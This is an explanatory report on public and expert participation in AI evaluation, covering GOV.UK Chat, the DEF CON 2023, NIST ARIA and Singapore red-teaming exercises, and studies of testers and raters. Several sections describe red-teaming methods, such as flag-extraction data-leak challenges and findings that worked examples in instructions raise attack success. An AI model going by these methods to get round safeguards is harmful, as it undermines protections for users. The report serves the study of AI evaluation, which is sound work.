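# How lay people, affected communities and domain experts take part in evaluating AI systems

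## What structured evaluation is and where outsiders can take part

A structured evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a test with defined tasks, participants, scoring and reporting. Companies that build AI systems and governments that use them run such tests to find out how often a system fails and whom its failures could hurt. Engineers do much of this work, often with automated question sets. Some organisations now also bring in outsiders: members of the public, people from groups that a system may harm, and professionals such as doctors, lawyers or election officials.

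Tests of GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, show why the choice of tester matters. The chatbot answers questions about benefits, tax, childcare and visas, using only the government's published guidance. Its developers ran two pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), subject experts and automated tools together rated 90% of answers accurate, up from 76% at the first benchmark. The safety filters stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving inappropriate answers. The developers also found that some people got no answer because their questions were ambiguous, so they made the chatbot ask for clarification.

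In May 2026, tax specialists at the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) put common tax questions to the GOV.UK chatbot. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a question from a pensioner with a £33,000 pension, who asks whether to give back the winter fuel payment, a state contribution to heating bills. The answer began with a confident no. But repayment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a pensioner with other income might well owe the money. The answer went on to suggest checking, but the specialists worried that people would stop at the first line. The chatbot also gave a wrong answer about capital gains tax on giving a house to a sister. LITRG suspected that the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below 90%, though the sample was small.

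Charities that work with people in poverty were more concerned about those who would be unable or afraid to use the chatbot, whom an accuracy score doesn't count. In Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*, they pointed out that it worked only in English and only on fairly recent phones. Lizzie Cho, who runs the London charity Nova, said local people feared their personal data could affect their benefits. The government replied that users need not share personal information and that the system blocks details such as phone numbers. The concerns were charity staff's impressions, not test results or claimants' own accounts.

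A chatbot's answer can get every rule right and still lead someone to drop a valid claim. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), legal experts who looked at chatbots' immigration advice worried that it would discourage people from seeking legal relief open to them. Amnesty International UK raised a similar concern about GOV.UK Chat and social security.

### The kinds of test

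*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates measurement from evaluation. Measurement assigns a number or category to some attribute of a system, and evaluation interprets the result in its context. The 90% for GOV.UK Chat is a measurement, while judging whether that is good enough for a pensioner deciding what to do about a heating payment is evaluation. The standard measuring tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers can run on many systems to compare them. Benchmarks are quick to run, but they leave out what people do with the answers.

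That gap can be large. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) studied advice on SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. They wrote 770 difficult questions, had two quality-control auditors confirm each answer, and gave 45-question tests to 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right. Others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers had set between 53% and 100%. With suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate, caseworkers reached only about 76%, because they did not always follow good advice. They also followed bad advice, and on easy questions a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. Testing the chatbot alone would not have shown either effect.

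Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. The term comes from computer security. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Expert red-teaming is done by people skilled in attacks or in the subject matter, public red-teaming by people who need no such skill, and automated red-teaming by software that generates the attacks. Public red-teaming became widely known through a 2023 event at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

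In a field test, ordinary people use a system for realistic tasks without trying to break it, ideally over several days or weeks. In part of the GOV.UK pilot, for example, 15 people kept diaries of their use for a week. A field test can show how often the failures found by red-teaming occur in normal use.

An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may affect and how. It is usually done before deployment and need not involve running the system. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* describes a version for health agencies, in which staff ask whether a planned system could worsen health disparities or stigmatise particular communities.

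### The people and organisations involved

A lay participant takes part without professional expertise in AI or in the field being tested. An affected community is a group whose members bear a system's effects, whether or not they use it. For example, a benefits claimant can be affected by a chatbot that only their caseworker uses. A domain expert is a professional in the field where a system is used, such as a physician or an election official. The categories overlap. A claimant who tries out a benefits chatbot is both a lay participant and a member of an affected community. Some tests use in-group raters, who judge outputs about their own group.

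Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, prefer to call people with lived experience "experiential experts", and their fieldwork in Togo shows why. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Togolese government used machine learning on mobile phone metadata (records about phone use) to decide who qualified for cash payments. Specialists and rural villagers each raised concerns that the other group did not. The specialists, who worked in privacy and development, worried about surveillance, consent and the re-identification of individuals, while the villagers worried about what would happen if a spouse, a household or the neighbours saw the data.

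The researchers nearly missed the villagers' concerns because they first asked people to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, which often drew blank stares. When they then explained the data with pictures and stories and asked how people would feel if particular others saw it, the villagers had plenty to say.

The evaluated party is the organisation whose system or conduct testers assess. It may be a developer, an organisation that builds an AI model or product, or a public agency, a government body that uses an AI system in its work. The Government Digital Service is both, although the underlying model comes from the company Anthropic. LITRG acted as a third-party evaluator, an assessor that neither built the system nor uses it. An official risk assessment is a judgement of an AI system's risks that a government body issues or relies on.

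### Five points of entry

Outsiders can do more than type questions into a finished product. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, identifies five parts of a quantitative evaluation where public participation can improve the science. Nathan Matias, of Cornell University, studies the behaviour of people and algorithms, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit. HRDAG summarises the five points in *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025).

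**Equipoise.** In medicine, equipoise is genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. Matias and Price use the word for a condition in which people who disagree, or are unsure what to do, commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. The Government Digital Service and LITRG tested different questions and ended up with different impressions. If they had agreed beforehand on a set of tax questions and a rule for scoring half-right answers, each would have had a reason to accept the resulting figure, whatever it was.

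**Measurement.** Outsiders can help decide what to measure. HRDAG gives the example of using health care costs as a stand-in for health. Costs also fall when sick people stop going to the doctor, which patients and nurses are well placed to point out. In Chicago, the police department published only its own summaries of complaints against officers until a court forced it to release the texts. The Invisible Institute, a local non-profit organisation, recruited hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise them. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025) reports that the volunteers found sexual assaults that the department had labelled as something more routine, such as an improper search. Researchers then trained a model on the volunteers' categories and used it to sort the remaining complaints, whereas a model trained on the department's labels would have repeated the department's errors.

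**Explanation.** People around a system can help explain why it behaves as it does. In a field experiment that Matias published in 2023, encouraging readers to fact-check articles influenced how a recommendation algorithm spread unreliable news. The algorithm's behaviour depended partly on what readers did, so an engineer who looked only at the code could not have fully explained it.

**Inference.** An evaluator has to generalize from the available data to other people and cases, and a model that predicts from past records can repeat the bias in those records. HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union examined the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families in a Pennsylvania county's child welfare system, and found that it unfairly labeled certain families "high risk". HRDAG says the project shows the value of involving the public in correcting such bias.

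**Interpretation.** People can disagree about how serious a result is. The builders of GOV.UK Chat noted that many of its inaccurate answers cover only part of a question. An engineer may see such an answer as nearly right, but LITRG's example of a pensioner shows how it can do harm if it leaves out the condition that applies to the person asking.

The article is a perspective piece that draws partly on the authors' own projects. Its cases show that public involvement can catch errors that specialists missed, but not how often it does so or how often it adds nothing. More than a hundred people contacted the authors after publication, according to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026). The network now holds monthly meetings for such projects. Its members admire MindBench, a project that evaluates language models for mental health. People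 with a history of mental illness can rate outputs there, or take a larger role and help set the project's direction.

### Two uses of public feedback

How an organisation uses outsiders' contributions is a separate matter from where outsiders take part. In interviews, 28 professional, amateur and educational red-teaming practitioners usually described two roles for the public: giving instrumental feedback, which is used as data to improve a system, and giving deliberative feedback, which forms part of democratic oversight whether or not it improves the system.

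Instrumental feedback reduces a broad concern to something engineers can act on, while deliberative feedback starts from a particular output and widens the discussion to priorities and power. As instrumental feedback, the misleading answer the pensioner received becomes one labelled example in a dataset, and perhaps slightly changes an error rate. As deliberative feedback, it might start a public argument about whether a government should answer such questions by chatbot at all, and who should pay when the answer is wrong. LITRG reminds its readers that the responsibility currently stays with the taxpayer.

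The practitioners saw problems with the instrumental kind. One who works in industry pointed out that chatbots collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but nobody outside the companies knows how these affect retraining. A college student who took part in a public red-teaming competition liked the prospect of a fairer distribution of power, but suspected the companies were mainly harvesting valuable data.

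An American debate of the 1920s underlies the two kinds of feedback. In *Public Opinion* and *The Phantom Public*, the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern life had become too complex for citizens to be informed on every question of government. He thought experts should manage the substance, while the public should concern itself with whether rules existed and were followed, and use its power to back or oppose those in charge. The philosopher John Dewey agreed that inquiry needs experts, but denied that they could know what people need without being told. He argued that a government of experts whom the masses could not inform would be an oligarchy run for the few. Citizens had to be able to judge what experts' findings meant for their common concerns, he thought, but didn't need the skill to carry out the investigations themselves. Instrumental feedback fits fairly easily into Lippmann's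 view, since the experts still decide what to do with the data. Deliberative feedback needs something closer to Dewey's, in which the public also has a say in what counts as a problem.

### Reasons and doubts

One of the two main reasons advocates give for participation is that it leads to better findings. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, on AI in health care, calls the early and continuous involvement of affected people a prerequisite for valid evaluation, because they know what counts as benefit, harm and acceptable risk in their own circumstances. On this view, an evaluation without them may measure the wrong thing, even if its measurements are precise.

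The other reason to involve outsiders is legitimacy. People who live with a system's effects should have a say in judging it, even if they find nothing the engineers had missed. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* applies this argument to AI governance as a whole, warning that decisions made without the people they affect will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash. Some advocates also claim that participation makes people trust the results, but that needs separate evidence.

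The most practical doubt is that work on real-world context takes more time and resources than benchmarking, a view that Schwartz and colleagues report is common. For the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat alone, the builders ran 99 remote usability tests, recorded 30 hours of video interviews and observations, and reviewed and scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers. A small agency may have nobody to do this. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* adds that communities get tired of being consulted.

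Many scientists also doubt that outsiders have the skill. Price writes in HRDAG's newsletter that researchers often consider participation ethically right but fear that it will degrade the science. Matias and Price try to answer objections such as subjectivity, unreliable data and findings that do not generalise beyond the participants.

People who favour participation worry about tokenism at least as much as sceptics of participation do. According to *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026), much so-called participatory work legitimises systems whose design is already settled, without sharing any authority over them. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a systematic review of work on cancer care, found that most studies measured whether people liked a tool and could use it. Few studies examined fairness or accountability, and the review found little evidence that participants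 had influenced safety decisions.

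## Public red-teaming exercises: recruitment, instructions and scoring

Most AI red-teaming exercises have four steps, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results for use in fixing that system and testing later ones. The report draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events.

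Singh and colleagues distinguish several types of red-teaming exercise. The dominant type is prompting, in which people or programs send messages to a model and adapt to its replies. Some testers play a malicious user who wants to breach the system or commit a crime. Others stress-test the model by putting it in unusual conditions to see whether it stays accurate and fair. Armies and computer-security teams practise a broader kind of red-teaming that also examines the organisation around a system, including the everyday routines that lead to accidents. The researchers want AI red-teaming to borrow more from this approach. They also object that public events let people test only systems that already exist.

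### DEF CON, 2023

SeedAI, Humane Intelligence and the conference's AI Village organised the 2023 event at DEF CON, a prompting exercise with almost no entry requirements. TRT World quoted Rumman Chowdhury, the lead coordinator, as wanting thousands of people with a wide range of lived experience and expertise. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that about 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened on the first day, that SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, and that 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the eight developers that supplied models.

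Participants chose from 21 challenges, which the organisers based on a White House blueprint for rights in the age of AI. For example, they could try to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or misstate an American law. KQED described a game board that offered 20 points for a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for bias against a group of people. The winner scored 510 points with 21 accepted submissions and received a graphics card worth $4,500.

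Participants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. They held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384, of which graders accepted 2,702. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) put the success rate at 15.5%, which is the accepted share of all conversations. The accepted share of submissions is about 42%. The organisers' slides give 45.39%, which does not follow from their own counts. Participants were looking for failures and chose what to submit, so neither figure is the chance that an ordinary user would meet a failure. The acceptance rate for submissions varied by topic, and ITPro Today reported rates of 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for invented geography and 45% for law.

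Participants also chose what to test, and some topics received far more attention than others. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, compared with 275 about false information on citizens' rights and 191 about overcorrection, in which a model answers differently about a minority group than about the majority. A short list of failures on citizens' rights might therefore mean only that few people tried to find them.

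The organisers could not fairly compare the eight models either. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with extra safety layers around it, according to the organisers' summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). They also found that many successful attempts were hard to tell from ordinary use, so an innocent user could get the same result by accident.

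The AI Village changed the task soon after its 2023 exercise. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, an account by a prize-winner, describes the follow-up. Instead of one-off failures, participants had to find major flaws that were missing from the model card, where a developer lists what a model should and should not do.

### From open call to report: the ARIA pilot and CAMLIS

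In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise with the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as part of the pilot of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST convened the exercise and was not itself being tested.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the exercise's first round, which was held online. Anyone aged 18 or over who lived in the United States could take part, though the organisers particularly encouraged AI researchers, security professionals, data scientists, lawyers, software engineers and policymakers. The round was also the qualifier for a later in-person event.

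In its orientation slides, NIST told the red teamers to make an application fail. It distinguished this from model testing, which confirms that an application can do what its maker claims, and from field testing under regular use. NIST then gave the red teamers written instructions for three scenarios, which it printed in full in its report on the pilot (NIST, 2025). In TV Spoilers, they tried to get a chatbot to reveal plot twists. In Meal Planner, they sought food advice that broke a user's dietary requirements, such as a recipe with an allergen. In Pathfinder, they sought false travel information stated with confidence, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. A chatbot also failed if it withheld information it should have given.

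NIST chose harmless subjects to stand in for more serious risks. Television spoilers represented private or dangerous information; meal plans represented the risks of personalised systems, including harmful bias; and travel advice represented confident falsehoods in general. This spared testers disturbing material, but it leaves open whether a system that reveals spoilers would also reveal medical records.

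Each session paired one tester with one application. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot as a whole, while Kennedy and colleagues count three language models as the red teamers' targets. After each scenario, the red teamers answered a questionnaire about how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort that took and whether they could easily tell when the application had failed. They could also report harmful output that fell outside the scenario.

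Seven annotators then worked through 508 dialogues from all three kinds of testing. Four of them assessed risk, recording 964 judgements in total. In 185 they found that the application had broken a guardrail, meaning a rule about what it may and must not release. In 445 they found that it had not. In 111, about one in nine, they could not tell, even with subjects like recipes and plot twists. The other 223 have no verdict because the annotator had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to the previous question. NIST's calibrated set is smaller and has no undecided cases, with 49 violations and 218 non-violations.

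NIST turned the judgements into scores of up to 10, where a higher score means more risk. The red-teaming score averages the annotators' labels with the testers' own answers, and the testers' answers gave the lower figure in all three examples NIST published. One travel application scored 2.88 for red-teaming and 0.72 on a fixed set of prompts, which suggests that the testers brought out problems the prompts had missed. A meal planner scored higher on the fixed prompts (6.30) than for red-teaming (3.39). NIST warns against comparing the examples with each other, since each pairs a different application with a different task.

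The report appeared in November 2025, about a year after the exercise. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

The final took place from 24 to 26 October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. The organisers drew the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the online round. Four model owners had applied to have their office software tested, which could do things such as generate video from text or answer questions about documents. The testers worked in two teams and tried to make the products fail in six risk categories from a NIST list. They also assessed whether the list was a useful guide to red-teaming, which gave them some say in how an official body sorts risks. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that exercises like this deliver meaningful results. Their overview gives no count of what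 the testers at CAMLIS found and does not name the government partner, so readers cannot use it to check that conclusion.

### Singapore, 2024 and 2026

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recruited by invitation. Together with Humane Intelligence and a partner institute in each of nine Asia-Pacific countries, it looked for people who knew a country's language and culture. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies travelled to Singapore, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Recruiting this way can produce a group that is not a cross-section of its country. The six members of the Japanese group no doubt know Japan well, but they came from two universities, a research centre for language models, the national AI safety institute and a deep learning association, according to the University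 of Tokyo (2024).

The exercise focused on cultural bias, which the participants helped to define. At two online workshops in October, the organisers asked them for at least ten examples of bias, in English and in their own languages, and had them vote on the categories of greatest concern in their countries. Indian participants ranked caste as their greatest concern, though it was not a category in the American benchmark the organisers had started from. Vietnamese participants pointed to a bias against younger people, the reverse of the age bias familiar in the West.

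Few of the participants were AI experts, so the organisers trained them on the platform and showed them examples of acceptable and unacceptable prompts. Participants were told to "replicate normal interactions with an AI model" and not to hack it. In Singh and colleagues' terms, this was a stress test without a malicious user. Participants in each country tested three of four models, first in English and then in a regional language. The organisers used code names to hide which models were being tested.

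Testers flagged biased answers and gave a reason for each, and an annotator accepted or rejected each flag. The annotators had trained for half a day, partly on borderline cases between fact and stereotype. A success earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two, and one point if it took three. The organisers added bonuses for covering most of the five bias categories, for finding many failures within one category, and for using non-repetitive approaches.

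Annotators accepted 67.2% of the flagged answers in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA cautiously takes this as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' command of each language influenced the figures. Each country had its own annotator for the regional language, while staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers. Part of the gap may therefore come from stricter or less familiar graders in English, and the published percentages are not enough to separate this effect from a difference in safeguards.

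IMDA also found that 86.1% of the successes took a single prompt, and concluded that bias is easy to draw out. But testers had a strong incentive to use only one prompt, because a success with one earned three times as much as a success with three. The organisers set this rule because they wanted to build an automated benchmark of single prompts from the results. Their aim was sensible, but the rule steers testers away from harms that build up over a conversation. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse datasets for red-teaming. They found that risks also arise in conversations of several turns and in mixed languages and cultures, and that the practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook the user and the context.

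In January 2026 Singapore held a second challenge, with more than 80 nominated experts from 14 countries. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), the task this time was to make simulated applications leak data. Participants had three hours for seven challenges in English and the same seven in a regional language. The organisers hid a string of text, called a flag, in each application, and participants could extract it and submit it for points. A computer can check a flag, so the organisers avoided the grading disputes that come with testing for bias. The method doesn't work for stereotypes, though, because it can only test for failures that a string of text can represent.

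The organisers rewarded speed by giving the first person to solve a challenge the full 450 to 500 points and lowering its value as others solved it. The organisers also banned collaboration and gave each participant different flags so that nobody could copy another's answer. Everyone solved at least one challenge in English and one in a regional language, but only six people solved every challenge.

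IMDA sorted the attacks into four categories and again reports more weakness in regional languages. Attempts in those languages succeeded more often in three categories, by 31, 11 and 1 percentage points, but less often in the fourth, by 11 points. IMDA also saw identical prompts leak data on one occasion and not on another, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model will resist the attack.

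When a flag cannot show whether an attempt succeeded, organisers can have a panel of judges decide. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* of the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, an attempt counts as successful if two of three judges approve it. Failed attempts carry no penalty, which encourages people to submit anything that might pass. The only deterrent is that ties are decided by the higher success rate.

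### What selecting the best testers gains and loses

The experts IMDA invited in 2024 produced far more accepted findings per person than the participants at DEF CON or the 308 people from seven countries who joined an online follow-up that December.

| Exercise | Participants | Submitted | Accepted | Accepted per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 | 2,702 (42%) | 1.2 |
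| Singapore 2024, in person | 54 | 2,209 | 1,335 (60%) | 25 |
| Singapore 2024, online | 308 | 3,104 | 1,887 (61%) | 6 |

The last column is a simple division, and IMDA's own figure for the in-person event is about 30. The column does not measure skill alone, because the tasks, time available and rules all differed, and bias in everyday answers may be easier to find than a hidden card number. The online participants in Singapore could also log in whenever they liked over twelve days, so some may have tried only once or twice. Still, annotators accepted their submissions at almost exactly the same rate as those of the invited experts.

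An organiser with three days, four products and limited space, as at CAMLIS, has good reason to choose people who have already shown that they can make a system fail, since they need less training and waste less of the graders' time. But a qualifying score reflects only what the qualifier rewarded. People could reach the final by extracting spoilers, but they could not earn points for noticing that a product misreads a dialect or gives advice that a poor household cannot follow. The Togolese villagers who worried about what their spouses and neighbours might see would probably have been eliminated in the first round. Kennedy and colleagues describe the CAMLIS testers as a team from many backgrounds, cultures and disciplines but give no breakdown.

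A short calculation shows when breadth matters. Suppose that testers belong to different groups and that one tester from group g has a chance p_g of noticing a particular failure. If the panel has n_g testers from each group, the chance that at least one person notices is

1 − Π(1 − p_g)^(n_g)

A single tester in group g misses the failure with probability 1 − p_g, so all n_g testers in that group miss it with probability (1 − p_g)^(n_g). The symbol Π means that these terms are multiplied together for all the groups, which gives the probability that every tester misses the failure. Subtracting that from 1 gives the probability that at least one tester finds it.

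One answer that a tester flagged in Singapore shows why p_g can differ so much. A model wrote a conversation among three prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug offender a Malay one. A reader who doesn't know the names would see nothing wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider to Singapore has a 2% chance of noticing the problem and an insider a 20% chance. Fifty outsiders then have about a 64% chance of finding it (1 − 0.98^50), and ten insiders about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10). Together, the two groups have about a 96% chance. It would take 111 outsiders to do as well as the ten insiders.

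The same arithmetic applies to a qualifying round. Suppose nine of 457 entrants belong to a community whose members each have a 20% chance of noticing some failure, and nobody else can see it. If everyone tests the system, the chance of finding the failure is about 87%. If the organisers keep only the 30 top scorers, and scores are unrelated to community membership, the chance drops to about 11%, because more likely than not none of the nine reaches the final.

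In this formula, adding a tester never makes detection less likely. Low skill alone is therefore no reason to turn anyone away, though a shortage of seats, model access or graders may be. Organisers who have to limit numbers could reserve some places for people from communities the product will affect, regardless of their scores.

All this assumes independence, meaning that one tester's success or failure is unrelated to another's. Real exercises break this assumption because testers who get the same training and examples tend to look in the same places, and a final selects people who did well at the same tasks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the training points fifty testers towards a failure, that each then has a 20% chance of noticing it, and that none of them would notice it otherwise. Each tester's overall chance is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of them notices the failure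 is about 10%, compared with 64% if they were independent.

When testers work in teams, their results also depend on each other, which isn't always bad, since one member's discovery can lead another to something new. An annotator grading the reports will reject every report of a stereotype they don't recognise, no matter how many testers submit one. A panel with ten testers who have inside knowledge of a community therefore needs at least one person with that knowledge among its graders.

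### What the instructions change

Organisers also influence the results through the instructions they write. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier works, of which 38 used human testers and 190 used automated ones. They found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some organisers asked testers to look for a single kind of harm, while others asked for any bad behaviour. The instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words, the time allowed from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the required expertise from none to a professional licence. Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm may therefore give their testers almost entirely different instructions.

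To measure the effect, the researchers took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI safety institute had written for human testers. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) and three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. A model then followed each version to produce 100 attacks against each of five target models, or 22,500 in all. The researchers discarded faulty responses, which left 20,812. Another model scored each response out of 10, and an attack counted as successful if the response scored 6 or more.

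Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. Success was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Short and long instructions led to more success than medium-length ones. How specifically the instructions named the target harm had a smaller effect. The success rate was 18.3% for a broad type of harm, 16.1% for a narrower type and 17.3% for one specific harm. The rise from 16.1% to 17.3% came entirely from attacks involving psychological harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more specific.

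Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers the target model's refusals, while a narrow brief on autonomy gives the attacker fewer approaches to try. Changing the kind of harm changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model, which changed them by about 1.31. The researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the work with a leading commercial model, as attacker and as target.

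The experiment's main weakness is that every tester was a model. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace research with people, and the result for definitions shows why. They suspect that a formal definition of harm may trigger a safety refusal. That is plausible for a language model trained to decline such requests, but a linguist or a nurse would not refuse for that reason and might well search better after reading the definition. The result for examples seems more likely to apply to people, because they also imitate patterns they are shown. However, testers could try a narrower range of prompts if they all imitate the same example.

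The evidence on examples and definitions is also weaker than one might expect from the number of attacks. The researchers assigned the type of harm and the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions were already part of the five original texts. Any other difference between those texts could have caused the effect.

Organisers also want more from instructions than a high success rate. IMDA needed agreed descriptions of bias so that annotators in nine countries would grade consistently, and would have needed them even if they had reduced the number of findings. Feffer and colleagues ask organisers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the 13 dimensions, because few findings in some area may reflect the instructions as much as the system. NIST and IMDA both published theirs. Readers of the ARIA instructions can see that all three red-teaming scenarios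 came with examples of what counts as a failure, and can take this into account when interpreting the scores.

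## Affected communities as testers, and what testing costs them

Black Tech Street, a Tulsa organisation that wants to get Black residents into technology jobs, took 65 people to the 2023 exercise at DEF CON. According to The Black Wall Street Times (2024), some of them noticed that certain models blamed "Black rioters" for starting the massacre of 1921. In fact, a white mob destroyed Greenwood, the city's prosperous Black district. Anyone with a history book could have spotted the error, but only if they had thought to ask about the massacre. Arati Prabhakar, of the White House science office, said in OPB's *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (2023) that what a system produces depends on what people ask it, so it matters who the testers are.

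People targeted by a prejudice know the situations in which it comes up. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a young private tutor in South Korea who had heard that parents in one area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He wondered whether parents really talked that way, and he based one of his chatbot tests on what he had heard.

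Testers from affected communities also recognise slights that outsiders may miss. Some chatbots in the Korean study treated discrimination against graduates of lesser-known universities as a fact of life and advised the user to overcome it through personal effort. The participants consistently judged this advice harmful because it treated a social problem as a personal one, though an outsider might take it as encouragement.

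### Matching testers to the targeted group

In January 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google tried to measure both advantages in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 313 people, who produced and rated 8,360 conversations with a language model. In some conversations, participants tried to get the model to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a racial or gender group. Members of the targeted group made half of these attempts, and outsiders made the rest. Their success rates did not differ significantly.

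The two groups' ratings did differ. In-group raters judged that the model had broken the rules in 45% of these conversations. The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its table gives 39%, and even that is hard to reconcile with the table's separate outsider figures for hate speech and stereotypes, which are both 41%. The gap is clearest for hate speech, where in-group raters found a violation in 50% of cases. For stereotypes they found one in 44%, and the three-point difference could easily be chance.

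Kim and colleagues cite STAR as evidence that in-group raters found the same conversation more harmful than out-group raters did. But only 17% of the conversations had raters from both groups, so part of the gap may come from differences between the conversations.

The raters' written reasons also differed. In-group raters objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Out-group raters were more likely to excuse a model that had refused or added a disclaimer, and to blame one that left a user's prejudice unchallenged. The Korean participants don't fit that last pattern, since they often considered a chatbot complicit when it failed to contradict a biased remark. One group's sensitivities may therefore not carry over to another.

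Later work is relevant to the question but doesn't repeat STAR's comparison. *Rating the Raters* (2026) cites earlier findings that people label a comment differently when it targets their own group. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), researchers asked men and women to predict how others would judge a text. Both were less accurate when predicting the other sex's judgements, and women predicting men's judgements were the least accurate. So dominant groups aren't the only ones who have difficulty predicting another group's judgements.

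STAR therefore supports using community members as judges more than as attackers. An organiser could have other people produce the conversations and ask the affected community only to rate them, but would still have to decide how much weight to give those ratings. STAR's success rates don't show whether insiders produce more realistic failures, which is the advantage the Korean participants claimed to have.

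### The Korean study

*Jibangdae* is a derogatory Korean word for universities outside the Seoul area. Their graduates may face worse treatment from employers and in dating and marriage. People easily mistake this prejudice for a fair judgement of ability, because admission to a top university seems to depend on effort alone, although family income and where applicants live also affect it.

Kim and colleagues advertised on two online forums, and 117 people responded. The researchers selected 20 students and graduates of regional universities, aged 19 to 38, and paid each $38 for a video session of two to two and a half hours. After a 20-minute introduction, participants spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot of their choice to express prejudice against people like themselves. They made 82 attempts, of which they judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

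They filled in the same questionnaires before and after the task. In the table below, stigma consciousness is how much people expect others to judge them by their group. Collective self-esteem is how highly they value that group and how highly they think others value it.

| Measure | Change | Size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative affect (unpleasant emotions) | rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
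| Stigma consciousness | rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | no significant change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive affect (pleasant emotions) | no significant change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

The size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much they varied from person to person. The last two sizes follow from the paper's test statistics. If the changes followed a bell curve, a size of 1.08 would mean about 86% of people became more distressed. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the task had no effect.

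The first three results are fairly solid and remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing six measures at once, but the fall in collective self-esteem does not. The evidence is weak for Kim and colleagues' suggestion that participants may have protected their view of themselves while their view of the group suffered. Individual self-esteem also fell a little, and a sample of 20 can reliably detect only changes of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more.

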